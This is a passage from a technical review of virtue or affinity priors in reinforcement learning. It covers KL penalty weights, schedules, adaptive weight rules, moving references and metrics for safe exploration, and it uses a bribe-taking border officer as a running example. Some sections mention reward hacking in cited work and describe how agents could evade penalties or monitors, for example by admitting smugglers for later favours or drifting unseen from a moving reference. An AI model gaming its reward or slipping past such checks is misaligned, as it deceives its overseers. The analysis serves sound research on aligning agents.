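The prior with equal probabilities favours no option, virtue or goal, yet it raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.57, almost as high as the 0.58 to 0.63 of the virtue priors. Its goal error was lower than that of any of the four single-virtue pairs, and its test score was within their range. Most of the general improvement over the baseline therefore did not require a virtue, and the virtue prior's own effect appears mainly in the virtue it targets.

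The virtue priors and the uniform prior may have worked for different reasons. For a player with three trait goals and the satisfaction goal, raising one trait's success from 52% to 99% adds about 0.12 to the success rate, which is at least half of the virtue priors' gain over the baseline. The uniform prior has no target virtue, so its gain must have come from better play in general.

In testing, agents without a penalty earned a task reward of 29.69, while agents with the uniform prior earned 34.79 and one pair with a meaningless preference for option numbers earned 44.8. Vishwanath and Omlin compare the uniform prior to standard techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. A simpler explanation is that the agents without a penalty were badly trained, since a perfectly trained policy for one agent in a fixed environment earns the most task reward when λ is zero.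 The theory doesn't strictly cover two agents that learn together, because a penalty on both could in principle lead them to a better joint outcome, but the most likely cause is still that an unpenalised agent got stuck early in training.

The way agents choose actions may explain why the uniform prior did not lower the reward. Vishwanath and Omlin describe an agent's choice as deterministic, which probably means that the agent plays whichever option has the highest probability. A squared penalty toward equal probabilities brings the options' probabilities closer together but, for a single decision, doesn't change their order. The agent would then still play the most rewarding option, and during training the penalty would keep it from committing to one option too soon. Deterministic play also changes what a virtue prior means. If one option has a probability of 0.6 and the others have 0.2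 each, the agent plays the first option every time rather than 60% of the time.

The four single-virtue pairs earned 21% to 30% less reward than the pair that earned 44.8. Comparing them with the weak baseline of 29.69 hides this loss, because all four earned more than that and so seem to have gained both virtue and reward. The loss may be larger than 21% to 30%, because nobody knows the highest reward that two well-trained agents could earn.

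### Virtuous players in failing relationships

Vishwanath and Omlin also gave some players affinities for several virtues. In one pair, the first player favoured discipline, curiosity and sincerity, and the second favoured gentleness and sincerity. In another, the first favoured discipline and curiosity, and the second favoured curiosity, gentleness and sincerity. Both pairs met 98% to 99% of the goals for their favoured virtues and 71% of their other goals, but their overall success rates were 0.63 and 0.58.

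An average cannot be lower than every number that goes into it, so the 71% must leave out the satisfaction goal, and the agents must have missed that goal more often than not. They developed the traits their characters were supposed to have but neglected the relationship. Measuring only the favoured virtues would have missed this failure, because the agents scored almost perfectly on them.

In the most demanding case, one player had all six virtues and the other had none. The second player met 86% of the corresponding goals when it had the virtues, and the first player met 98% when it had them. Vishwanath and Omlin attribute the lower figure to conflicts between virtues, but the first player faced the same conflicts. Swapping the players also changed the goal error from 34.32 to 58.18 and the test score from 38.9 to 21.54. The two roles follow the same rules, so differences this large probably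 come from chance in training.

Because the scenes are random, it should not matter which option number both players favour. Yet the success rates for the three matching pairs were 0.69, 0.68 and 0.52, and their test scores ranged from 15.1 to 31.7. Vishwanath and Omlin averaged ten trials for pairs with the same virtue, five for those with different virtues and seven for those with several virtues, and reported no measure of spread in their tables. The gap between 0.57 for the uniform prior and 0.63 for the best single-virtue pair could easily be noise, but the rise from about half to 98% or 99% in the target virtue is much too large and consistent to be noise.

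### Cooperation at a weight of 1000

In a separate experiment, Vishwanath and Omlin gave both players an affinity for satisfaction with the relationship and set λ to 1000. The share of satisfaction goals met rose from 8% to 95%, while the test score fell from 29.69 to −8.02. This is the clearest trade of task reward for a favoured disposition in the affinity literature.

The cooperative agents did not become worse at the rest of the game, however. They met 53% of trait goals, compared with 52% for the baseline agents, and no single trait changed by more than four percentage points. The baseline agents earned almost 38 more points of reward without meeting more trait goals. This may be because agents are rewarded for each step in the right direction, so they can collect points by pushing one trait far beyond its goal while neglecting another. Much of the reward the cooperative agents gave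 up therefore had little to do with winning.

This is a good argument for affinity penalties when the reward is faulty. A designer who notices that agents ignore their partners can use the prior to favour cooperation without rewriting the reward. But the designer could also have fixed the reward in this game by including the satisfaction players gain or lose when they match or differ. Vishwanath and Omlin did not test that alternative.

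The design of the game also helped the virtue prior. Both players see the same three options, and the rule favours the first one that raises satisfaction. As long as both players are below 30, the prior therefore works as a convention that steers them to the same option, and choosing it usually earns the matching bonus as well.

In this environment, agents did about as well as the cooperative agents when both players favoured option 1, a convention with no moral content. They had a success rate of 0.68, a goal error of 15.67 and a test score of 15.1. The cooperative agents had a slightly lower goal error, at 13.13, but also a slightly lower success rate, and they scored 23 points less.

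Vishwanath and Omlin infer from the large weight that agents are reluctant to cooperate and need an additional incentive. The formula for the squared penalty indicates the size of that incentive. With three options and a prior of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the favoured option starts with a lead of 0.4, and each point by which another option is more valuable reduces that lead by 1.5/λ. The agent therefore abandons the favoured option when another is worth at least about 0.27λ points more. At λ = 5 the threshold is 1.3 points, so an agent will act against its virtue in a scene for two points of reward. At λ = 1000 it is 267 points, more than any choice in the game could plausibly be worth.

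### What happened as the weight changed

Vishwanath and Omlin then trained cooperative agents at penalty weights λ from 10⁻³ to 10⁵. As λ grew, the share of satisfaction goals met approached 100%, while the test score fell steadily. The goal error also fell, mainly because the satisfaction goal of 30 is much larger than a typical trait goal, so meeting it removes the largest error.

The success rate had two peaks, one near λ = 0.1 and one near λ = 1000. This is consistent with the proof that a larger weight never increases task reward or the distance from the prior, because the success rate measures neither quantity. It counts goals met, and gives a satisfaction goal the same importance as a trait goal. As λ rises, an agent can lose some trait goals and gain satisfaction goals, so the total can rise or fall. When Vishwanath and Omlin left satisfaction out of the count, the second peak moved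 to λ = 100 and the general trend was downward. The theory does apply to the test score, which moved in the predicted direction.

The peak at 0.1 is harder to explain. Vishwanath and Omlin suggest that a small weight acts as general regularisation, as the uniform prior did, without much effect on individual virtues or on cooperation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate can rise only if players meet more trait goals or more satisfaction goals. By the calculation above, any advantage larger than 0.03 points outweighs the prior at a weight of 0.1, so the prior would decide only between options with almost equal rewards. Rewards in this game are whole numbers, so such ties should be common, and settling them in favour of satisfaction would help the relationship while giving up almost no reward. The peak could also be due to chance, given how much equivalent pairs differed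 elsewhere.

At the high end of the range, the success rate peaked at λ = 1000 and the test score kept falling, although the agents should have behaved almost identically once λ exceeded about 50. An option can alter at most seven levels by one point each, so the immediate rewards of two options differ by at most 14. By the same calculation, no such difference could outweigh the prior above that weight. Effects on later scenes might explain part of the discrepancy, but more likely training did not reach the best policy at each weight, so the curves reflect this particular training procedure as well as the trade-off itself.

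A designer would most like to see task reward plotted against conformity, with one point for each weight. The sweep has most of the data needed to draw this curve for cooperation, but Vishwanath and Omlin plotted each measure separately against λ and did not report how far the policies were from the prior. They published results for gentleness, discipline and the other traits only at λ = 5, though an agent at λ = 1 might have been just as gentle and earned more reward.

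The small number of actions also limits how far these results apply to larger problems. The grid agent had three moves, the investors had five assets, and the *Fog of Love* players had three options. With three options, a prior of 0.6 makes the favoured one three times as likely as any other, and a random choice picks it a third of the time. An agent with hundreds of possible actions would rarely find a virtuous one by chance, and its designer would have to decide which actions expressed the virtue.

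## Schedules: changing the weight during training

Ghasemi and Crowley expect λ to be difficult to choose in complex environments, so they plan to change it on a schedule. They also plan to limit the penalty to designated actions. They have tested neither idea and give no schedule. Maree and Omlin held λ at 2 for all 3,000 iterations of their grid experiment. The evidence on changing weights comes from studies of robot control and of generative models of text and images, none of which used a virtue prior.

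### The last weight decides the final policy

Under a KL penalty with a fixed prior, a single decision has exactly one best policy for each λ, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes for language models. That policy depends on the reward, the prior and the current weight, but not on earlier weights. Training that converges therefore ends at the best policy for the last weight, provided that weight applies for long enough. Lowering λ from 5 to 0.25 raises the officer's acceptance rate from 6% to 74%, and raising λ back to 5 returns the rate to 6%, however many bribes the officer took earlier.

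A schedule can still change how much harm the agent does during training. Suppose entrants offer the officer one bribe worth 1 on each of 1,000 training days, and the policy adjusts immediately whenever the weight changes.

| λ on days 1–500 | λ on days 501–1,000 | Bribes taken in training | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | about 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.34 | about 80 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1.34 | about 420 | 10% |
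| 5 | 0.25 | about 400 | 74% |

All three schedules that finish at a weight of 1.34 produce the same officer, but the one that starts at 0.25 leads to about five times as many bribes during training as the one that starts at 5.

### When early training leaves a trace

Real training stops after a finite number of steps, and some starting points are slow to leave. Write θ for the log-odds of accepting, log(p/(1 − p)), and θ₀ for its value under the prior. A learner that adjusts θ by following the slope of the KL-penalised objective moves at a speed proportional to

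$$p(1-p)\left[r - \lambda(\theta - \theta_0)\right]$$

The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the officer nearly always does the same thing. Suppose the officer trains without a penalty until it accepts 99.9% of bribes, and the designer then sets λ to 5. The first correction is about 70 times weaker than it would be for an officer that accepted half of them, or about 100 times weaker under the squared penalty. The officer does recover, but a short second phase could end before it has.

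Early training also determines what the agent has tried. With a prior of one in a million on accepting and a large λ, the officer might see a million offers before it discovers that bribes pay. Until then, it would be honest only because it hadn't learned this, and lowering λ would change little. This is less likely in Maree and Omlin's algorithm, because it adds random noise to the agent's actions. Its store of experience holds 2,048 time steps and takes in 256 new ones per iteration, so nothing collected under an earlier weight remains after eight iterations.

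The trace can also reduce task reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, constructed a problem with one prompt and a starting model that gives the best response at least one time in six. When they applied a basic policy-gradient method with exact gradients, the average reward rose steadily while the probability of the best response fell almost to zero. The method then needed exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty toward the starting model didn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-maximal reward was too weak to stop the collapse. A designer who saw an agent stall this way might blame the prior for lost reward that the training method caused.

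Early training may matter more when two agents learn together, as in *Fog of Love*, because the pair can settle on whichever convention they find first, and a later change in λ may not move both to another.

### Constant, falling and rising weights

The prior's influence changes during training even when λ is constant. An agent that starts with an arbitrary policy is usually far from a virtue prior, and the program can calculate the penalty exactly from the first step, while the critic's estimates of return are still close to guesses. The prior therefore has most influence early. Language models usually start at the reference itself, so for them the prior has least influence early. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) found that the KL term could increasingly dominate as training moved the model away from its reference, making policy updates smaller and smaller.

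A falling λ makes this early guidance explicit. The better argument for it is safety, since the officer takes fewer bribes while it is learning. The usual argument, that a learner should rely on prior knowledge until it has some of its own, is weaker for a virtue prior because the prior contains no knowledge of the task.

The final value of λ matters most. If λ falls to zero, a converged officer acts as if it had never had a prior, except where two actions are worth exactly the same. This fits poorly with Aristotle's account of habit, because the task reward gradually undoes the habit once the penalty is gone. A designer who wants the virtue to last still has to choose a final λ above zero that is acceptable permanently, such as 1.34 in the example.

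If λ rises during training, the agent learns the job first and the virtue later. The designer can measure how much reward the agent earns before the penalty is added and use that as a baseline for the reward lost. The agent does most of its harm early, so the method suits a simulator better than a real border post. The agent may also learn skills that depend on the vice. An officer who can pay the rent from bribes has less reason to become good at checking documents, and may have to relearn much of the job when λ rises.

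### Rules that hold a target divergence

With any of these schedules, the weight needed to produce a given behaviour still depends on the size of the reward. Holding acceptance at 10% takes λ ≈ 1.34 for a bribe of 1 and 2.68 for a bribe of 2. The designer could instead specify the conduct and let the program find the weight. With a prior acceptance rate of 5%, a rate of 10% corresponds to a divergence of about 0.0207, so the program would adjust λ to reach that divergence.

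Adjusting the weight during training is especially useful when the scale of the reward is unknown. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one language model learns from a reward implied by changes in another. The scale of that reward depends on settings that cannot be recovered from the finished models, so no single weight suits every pair of models. The method therefore adjusts the weight during training, based on the sign of the reward rather than a target divergence.

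Three rules for adjusting λ appear below, with D for the measured divergence and δ for the target. The doubling rule comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. After each policy update, the program

1. measures D;
2. halves λ if D is below δ/1.5;
3. doubles λ if D is above 1.5δ;
4. otherwise leaves λ alone.

The proportional rule comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*:

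$$e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D-\delta}{\delta},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

Clipping keeps the relative error e between −20% and 20%, so each update changes λ by at most 2%. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the rule because training runs with the same weight but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare.

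The multiplier rule treats D ≤ δ as a constraint and λ as the price of breaking it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(D - \delta)\right)$$

The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays inside, and η sets the step size.

The table shows each rule applied to an officer who is at the target with λ = 1.34 when bribes jump from 1 to 2. At the old weight, acceptance rises to 19% and the divergence to 0.125. The virtue prior is the reference, η is 10, and the officer's policy settles fully between updates.

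| Rule | λ after one update | Acceptance after one update | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 2.68 | 10% | no further change |
| Proportional | 1.37 | 18.6% | 10.4% after 32 updates |
| Multiplier | 2.38 | 10.9% | small steps toward 10% |

The doubling rule does best here only because the bribe also doubled. If the bribe had risen to 1.5, the right weight would have been 2.01. The rule would have doubled λ to 2.68, making the divergence too low, then halved it to 1.34, making the divergence too high, and gone on alternating. Acceptance would have swung between about 8% and 14%. A single step can jump over the acceptable range because doubling λ cuts a small divergence to about a quarter, while the highest acceptable divergence is only 2.25 times the lowest. Schulman and colleagues report that their algorithm was not very sensitive to the rule's constants, 1.5 and 2, but they measured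 divergence from the agent's previous policy, not from a fixed prior.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared fixed and adaptive weights on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Four fixed weights scored from 0.62 to 0.72, and three adaptive targets scored from 0.68 to 0.74. So the adaptive rule helped mainly by making the initial choice of weight matter less. A different method, which removes the incentive for large policy changes, scored 0.82.

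Recent work uses variants of these rules. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) keeps the doubling rule, with a target of 0.02 and a weight between 0.01 and 5. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies the weight by an exponential of D − δ, and *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes a multiplier-type adjustment. *Pixelis* (2026) also accounts for accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. It targets a divergence of 0.15 and a range of 0.10 to 0.20, with settings chosen to reach the target within 200 steps and overshoot it by less than 10%.

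### What a target does to a virtue

A target partly answers the objection that, under this method, a large enough reward can outweigh a virtue. If the salary changes from dollars to cents, or every bribe doubles, the program raises λ and the officer's conduct stays the same. This protection lasts only during training, because a finished policy has no λ to adjust.

The same rules also lower λ when temptation weakens. If bribes are worth only 0.1, the officer accepts 5.4% of them under a fixed weight of 1.34. A program that aims for a divergence of 0.0207 lowers λ to 0.134, and the officer again accepts 10%. The designer may have meant the divergence target as a limit on dishonesty, but the officer uses all of it even when there is little to gain. A lower bound on λ, here 1.34, would prevent this while still letting the weight rise for larger bribes.

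Averaging causes another problem. Suppose 10% of bribes are worth 10, the rest are worth 1, and the program adjusts a single λ to keep the average divergence at 0.0207. λ settles near 5.7. The officer then takes about 6% of the small bribes and 24% of the large ones, although the average is on target. With a separate λ for each size, about 1.34 for the small bribes and 13.4 for the large, the officer would take 10% of both. But the designer would have to group the temptations beforehand, and a rare group might have too little data to set its weight.

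### Weights that depend on the situation

Control regularisation, a method from robotics, sets the weight separately in each state according to the agent's confidence. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, mixed the learned action with the action of a simple hand-designed controller:

$$u = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,u_{\text{learned}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,u_{\text{prior}}, \qquad \lambda(s) = \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-C|\delta_{TD}|}\right)$$

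Here δ_TD is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the critic predicted and the value suggested by what happened next. C sets how strongly the weight responds to this error. A large error indicates that the agent has not learned the situation well, so the controller determines more of the action.

Cheng and colleagues proved that mixing multiplies the variance of the policy updates by 1/(1 + λ)², but can leave the policy up to λ/(1 + λ) of the way from the best policy to the prior. At λ = 4, the variance falls to 1/25 of its original value, but the policy can end up 4/5 of the way to the prior. They tested the method on balancing a pole, driving one car in a line of five, and a racing simulator. Fixed weights of about 4 and 5 worked best on the first two tasks. The adaptive weight did well on all three and gave the best policy in the racing simulator.

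Their priors were working controllers, so even partly following them accomplished part of the task. They also tried optimising a penalised objective directly, which earned less reward than mixing and still varied a lot between runs. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about affinity penalties.

Unlike a penalty, mixing limits how often the officer can accept bribes, whatever their size. If the officer followed the 5% prior in four decisions out of five and its own policy in the rest, it would accept between 4% and 24% of bribes. But the confidence rule would remove this upper limit as the officer gained experience. An officer that could predict exactly where each bribe led would have a temporal-difference error of zero, so the prior would get a weight of zero and the officer would follow only its own policy. The rule is sensible when the prior makes up for missing skill, but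 it gives a virtue prior the least influence over the officer that best understands how to profit from corruption.

The weight can also depend on how decided the prior is. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, multiplied the penalty in each state by a power of

$$J(s) = \frac{H_{\max} - H(\pi_0(\cdot|s))}{H_{\max}}$$

where H is the reference's entropy and H_max is the largest entropy possible. J is 1 when the reference is certain and 0 when it treats all options alike. They trained a small language model to add numbers of up to seven digits, and then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Most mistakes came at a few points where the model was unsure and had to depart from its old habits. Relaxing the penalty there gave clearly better accuracy than the standard penalty.

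For the border officer, J is 0.71 with a 95% prior on refusing and 0.28 with an 80% prior. With a prior of 50% on bravery, J is zero and the penalty disappears, so task reward alone decides. That suits a designer who chose 50% to express no view, but not one who wanted the officer to be brave on half the days. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and sets a weight for each training example, in a method that trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Setting weights this way would make a virtue prior harder to audit, since no single λ would describe how strictly the program had applied it.

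### Penalising only designated actions

If the penalty covered only accepting and rejecting bribes, as Ghasemi and Crowley's plan would allow, the officer could experiment with document checks from the first day, even under a large λ.

Under a squared penalty, the program can leave out the terms for the other actions because no term is ever negative. This fails under KL, whose terms measure distance only when they cover a complete set of probabilities. Suppose a designer wants to encourage refusal and keeps only the term for refusing, x log(x/0.95), where x is the probability of refusing. That term is lowest at x = 0.95/e, or about 0.35, so the penalty would push the officer to refuse only about 35% of bribes.

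The program can avoid this by rescaling the probabilities of the designated actions to add up to one before comparing them with the prior, so that the divergence no longer depends on how often the officer deals with bribes. If the officer accepts bribes in 2% of its actions and rejects them in 18%, the rescaled figures are 10% and 90%, and the divergence is again 0.0207.

The designer also has to find every action that can express the vice. An officer under pressure not to accept bribes might admit entrants with bad papers and collect a favour later. Admitting an entrant is outside the designated set, so the penalty would not apply.

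### A fixed prior and a moving reference

In much of the work on adaptive weights, including that of Schulman and colleagues, the penalty measures divergence from a reference policy that is updated as the agent trains. Such a penalty slows the policy's changes but doesn't limit how far it eventually moves from its starting point.

Huang and colleagues give the exact result for a program that finds the best policy at each step and makes it the new reference. After t steps, the policy is the one that a single penalty of weight λ/t toward the original reference would produce. The following figures are for an officer who starts at the 5% prior, with λ = 5 and a bribe of 1.

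| Updates | Equivalent fixed-prior weight | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6% |
| 5 | 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 28% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

The divergence from the latest reference never exceeds about 0.005 in this sequence, so an engineer who monitored only that number would think the run was stable while the officer became completely corrupt.

Moving the reference often helps task reward. Huang and colleagues prove that it avoids the stalling described above. In *Scaling Up RL*, the NVIDIA team trained a small language model with a KL weight of 0.0001 and reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, its programming score dropped sharply. The full procedure raised average scores over the starting model by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in programming, but it also included new data and other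 changes, so the resets account for only part of the gain.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether resets have any effect that a smaller weight would not. In theory, i resets have the same best policy as one fixed reference with the weight divided by i. In practice, no fixed weight matched the resets for a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. A stronger reward model scored its summaries higher than the reference ones 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty. Resets also did better for two other models but made almost no difference for a fourth. On a second set of tasks, they were slightly better than the ordinary penalty for one model size and worse for two. This is good evidence that the path of training can affect the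 final policy in large networks even when the best policy is the same in theory, although the effect was not reliably an improvement.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which trains image generators, found that a faster-moving reference sped up convergence but made the divergence unstable, usually along with severe reward hacking. For engineers who want to preserve a model's original abilities, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends keeping the reference fixed, and raising the penalty weight or stopping earlier if the model drifts.

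That advice applies even more strongly to a virtue prior. The NVIDIA team reset the reference because they wanted to surpass the starting model, and a static reference can penalise useful departures from it. A virtue prior is a standard of conduct, and resetting it to the agent's own behaviour would gradually weaken that standard, as in the earlier case of the officer who refused only 85% of bribes.

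A program can use both references. Give the fixed prior a weight of λ and the previous policy a weight of κ. For the officer's two actions, the best log-odds at each update are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{r + \lambda\,\theta_0 + \kappa\,\theta_t}{\lambda + \kappa}$$

When the policy stops changing, θ_{t+1} equals θ_t, and κ cancels to leave θ = θ₀ + r/λ, the same as with the fixed prior alone. With λ = 1.34, κ = 5 and a bribe of 1, an officer who starts by accepting half of all bribes accepts about 12% after ten updates and then approaches 10%. Raising κ makes each update smaller but doesn't change the 10% limit.

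## Measuring the trade-off: learning speed, final reward, safety in training and lasting conduct

Ghasemi and Crowley ask researchers to measure sample efficiency, asymptotic reward and safe exploration, but give no formula for any. The choice of formula matters because the usual one for each measure can make a penalised agent look better or worse than it is.

### Learning speed

Sample efficiency is the number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a task reward that the experimenter fixes in advance:

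$$N(R_{\text{target}}) = \min\{t : \hat R(t) \ge R_{\text{target}}\}$$

where R̂(t) is the task reward the policy earns after t steps of training. In the bribe example with a KL penalty and λ = 1, the best policy earns 0.13 out of a possible 1. If the target is 0.5, the officer never reaches it and N is infinite. An experimenter who averages only the successful runs then leaves out exactly the agents that the penalty held back.

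Counting the steps to 90% of each agent's own final reward has the opposite fault. With a huge λ, the officer only has to copy the prior, so it reaches its final income of about 0.05 almost at once and appears to be the fastest learner. A fair report includes both step counts and the share of runs that reached the common target.

A measure based on the whole learning curve avoids infinite values. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots that must stay within a safety limit, define reward efficiency as

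$$\text{RewEff} = \frac{\text{average of } \hat R(t) \text{ between } T_0 \text{ and } T_1}{\hat R^{\star}}$$

where training runs from T₀ to T₁ and R̂* is the best final reward among the compared methods. This mixes speed with the final level. An agent that earns half the best reward from the first step scores 0.5, and so does one that earns nothing for half of training and the full reward afterwards. For an affinity penalty, which may speed up learning and lower the final reward at once, reward efficiency alone cannot separate the two effects.

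### Final reward

Asymptotic reward is the average task reward over the last K evaluations, once the learning curve has flattened:

$$R_\infty(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat R_\lambda(t_k), \qquad \text{gap}(\lambda) = R_\infty(0) - R_\infty(\lambda)$$

The usual mistake in measuring final reward is to read it from the training objective, which at λ = 0.5 with the KL penalty is only half the reward the officer earns.

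An agent's training setup can also distort its score. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared four methods in Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources and fight creatures. Some agents trained in a version that ended the episode at the first violation, which left less time to earn reward. Singh and colleagues therefore scored every agent in the same environment, where a detector counted violations without changing the reward or ending the episode. The agent trained on game reward alone scored 37.1. In the task that forbade killing harmless creatures, the strictest version of each method scored about 31 to 32, roughly 16% lower.

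The reward gap is a reliable measure of the penalty's effect only if the agent at λ = 0 is well trained. In *Fog of Love*, agents regularised toward a uniform prior earned more task reward than agents with no penalty, probably because the unpenalised agents had trained badly. Experimenters should tune the unpenalised agent as carefully as the others, including its entropy bonus.

The experimenter also has to state how the finished policy chooses actions. Suppose the officer always takes its most probable action instead of sampling from its probabilities. With a bribe of 1 and the 5% prior under KL, it refuses every bribe when λ is above 0.34 and accepts every bribe when λ is below 0.34. The trade-off curve is reduced to two points, even though the underlying probabilities change smoothly with λ.

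### Violations during training and after it

Safe exploration is about the harm an agent does while it learns. If v_t is the number of violations at step t, the measure is a plain count over all T training steps, kept apart from the average count per episode after training:

$$V_{\text{train}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t, \qquad V_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} V_e$$

Here V_e is the number of violations in test episode e. Most results tables contain only the second figure, which leaves out violations during training. Under the schedules described earlier, officers with the same final acceptance rate of 10% took between about 80 and about 420 bribes before reaching it.

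Tomilin and colleagues found the same in practice. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to run below a speed limit, three of four safety methods broke the limit on violations during training, although all four satisfied it at the end. The method that learned fastest on average also violated the limit most during training on seven of eight tasks. They measure this with

$$\text{CumViol} = \text{average over training of } \frac{\max(0,\ \hat C(t) - d)}{d}$$

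where Ĉ(t) is the cost of an episode after t steps and d is the permitted cost, 25 in their experiments. A value of 0.5 means that the agent exceeded its budget by half on average.

The formula suits a robot that may occasionally brush against obstacles, but it suits bribery badly because an agent with a cost of 24 in every episode still scores a perfect zero. Setting d to zero makes the formula undefined, so an experimenter who tolerates no bribes should go back to the plain count. Ĉ(t) also comes from periodic evaluations of the policy, so it can miss harm from random actions the agent takes only to explore. Maree and Omlin's algorithm adds such noise to its actions, and any bribe an entrant pays while exploring should still count as harm.

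When costs are summed over steps, good steps should not cancel bad ones. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) therefore adds up only the amounts by which the expected cost at each step exceeds its limit, so the officer's unusual strictness on Tuesday does not offset Monday's bribe.

A prior can help to keep training safe if the prior is safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) plots performance and constraint cost throughout learning for agents that start from a conservative policy, and reports that its method improved performance on real hardware while satisfying the constraint. A virtue prior is not guaranteed to be safe. An officer who follows the 5% prior exactly will take about 50 bribes in 1,000 offers, so V_train in this example should be compared with 50 rather than with zero, which would require a ban.

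The count also depends on how many temptations arise. An officer who moves to a desk where fewer bribes are offered takes fewer bribes without refusing any. That may be a real improvement, but it differs from refusing more often, so an experimenter should report both total bribes and bribes taken per offer.

Averages can also hide the worst episodes after training. Singh and colleagues compared three agents with nearly equal average reward in the task that forbids killing harmless creatures. One trained on a weighted sum of reward and violations, and another trained under a limit on its average number of violations. The third trained on an objective that scored each episode separately and gave no credit for reward once the episode contained more than one violation.

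| Training objective | Average reward | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgement of each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The methods were indistinguishable on a graph of average reward against average violations. An affinity penalty averaged over visited states could have the same problem, so a test of it should include the worst tenth of episodes.

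The game's achievement flags record only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that kills ten cows gets the same record as one that kills a single cow. To avoid this undercount, Singh and colleagues counted creature deaths directly, but only in the finished agents. The study does not report violations during the billion steps of each agent's training, so it does not measure safe exploration.

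### A moral score that does not depend on the prior

Divergence from the prior is useful for checking that the penalty works, but it is a poor moral score. With the 5% prior, an officer who refuses every bribe has the same KL divergence, 0.051, as one who accepts about 13% of them. Training also minimises this divergence, so a low value shows only that the optimisation worked.

An independent score needs a record of harms labelled without consulting the prior, and it should cover effects on other people. For the border officer, it could count bribes taken, travellers wrongly turned away, and people hurt by smugglers the officer let in. The last two counts would expose an officer who stopped taking bribes but admitted the same smugglers in return for later favours. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses harm annotations of this kind in text games, with two agents as reference points,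 one that acts at random and one that consults the annotations.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers 98 small tasks based on the trolley problem and keeps the moral score separate from the reward for reaching a goal. Each task has a ranked list of norms, and a policy gets a score from 0 to 1 for each. The moral score is a weighted average of these, with weights that fall so steeply down the ranking that a small gain on a higher norm outweighs any loss on the norms below it.

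In one task, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever so that three others die instead, or push one person onto the track to save the five. Suppose the list ranks avoiding personal harm above minimising deaths, with weights of 200 and 1.

| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
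| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When personal harm is ranked first, two extra deaths change the score by only 0.002. When the ranking is reversed, pushing goes from the worst choice to the best. The combined score therefore depends mostly on the ranking, so readers also need the score for each norm.

The tasks also show why a moral score needs a random agent for comparison. In a variant where the agent can sacrifice itself, one safety method scored 0.849, worse than the 0.955 scored by random actions. An agent trained on task reward alone scored 0.192. The benchmark computes its scores from finished policies, by default over 100 episodes. Its separate cost signal for training counts an event such as pushing someone only once per episode, so adding up that signal would undercount repeated violations during learning.

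Before taking these measurements, the experimenter should check that the task gives an unpenalised agent a reason to break the moral rules. Another of Singh and colleagues' dilemmas forbade attacking distant enemies, but the agent trained on reward alone attacked them in only about 14 of every million steps. No method could improve on that, so comparing methods on this dilemma would be meaningless.

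### Does the conduct last?

Disposition retention is the share of virtuous conduct that survives a change in the agent's circumstances. Ghasemi and Crowley propose two such changes, an "incentive flip" and a "partner swap", without fixing a formula. A simple one is

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}}}$$

where m is an independent moral score, such as the share of bribes refused. The ratio on its own misleads, because an officer who refuses 10% of bribes before and after the change gets a perfect 1. Both levels should appear beside it.

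The bribe that pays 5 now and risks a fine of 8 the next day provides an example of an incentive flip. The officer is first trained with a 70% chance of detection, which makes refusing slightly better than accepting. The chance then drops to 20%, which makes accepting worth 3.56, and training continues with the same penalty until the policy settles. Under KL with λ = 1.34, refusals fall from 95% to 57%, a retention of 0.60. An officer trained without the KL penalty goes from refusing every bribe to refusing none, a retention of zero. The comparison is fair because the two officers were about equally honest before the flip.

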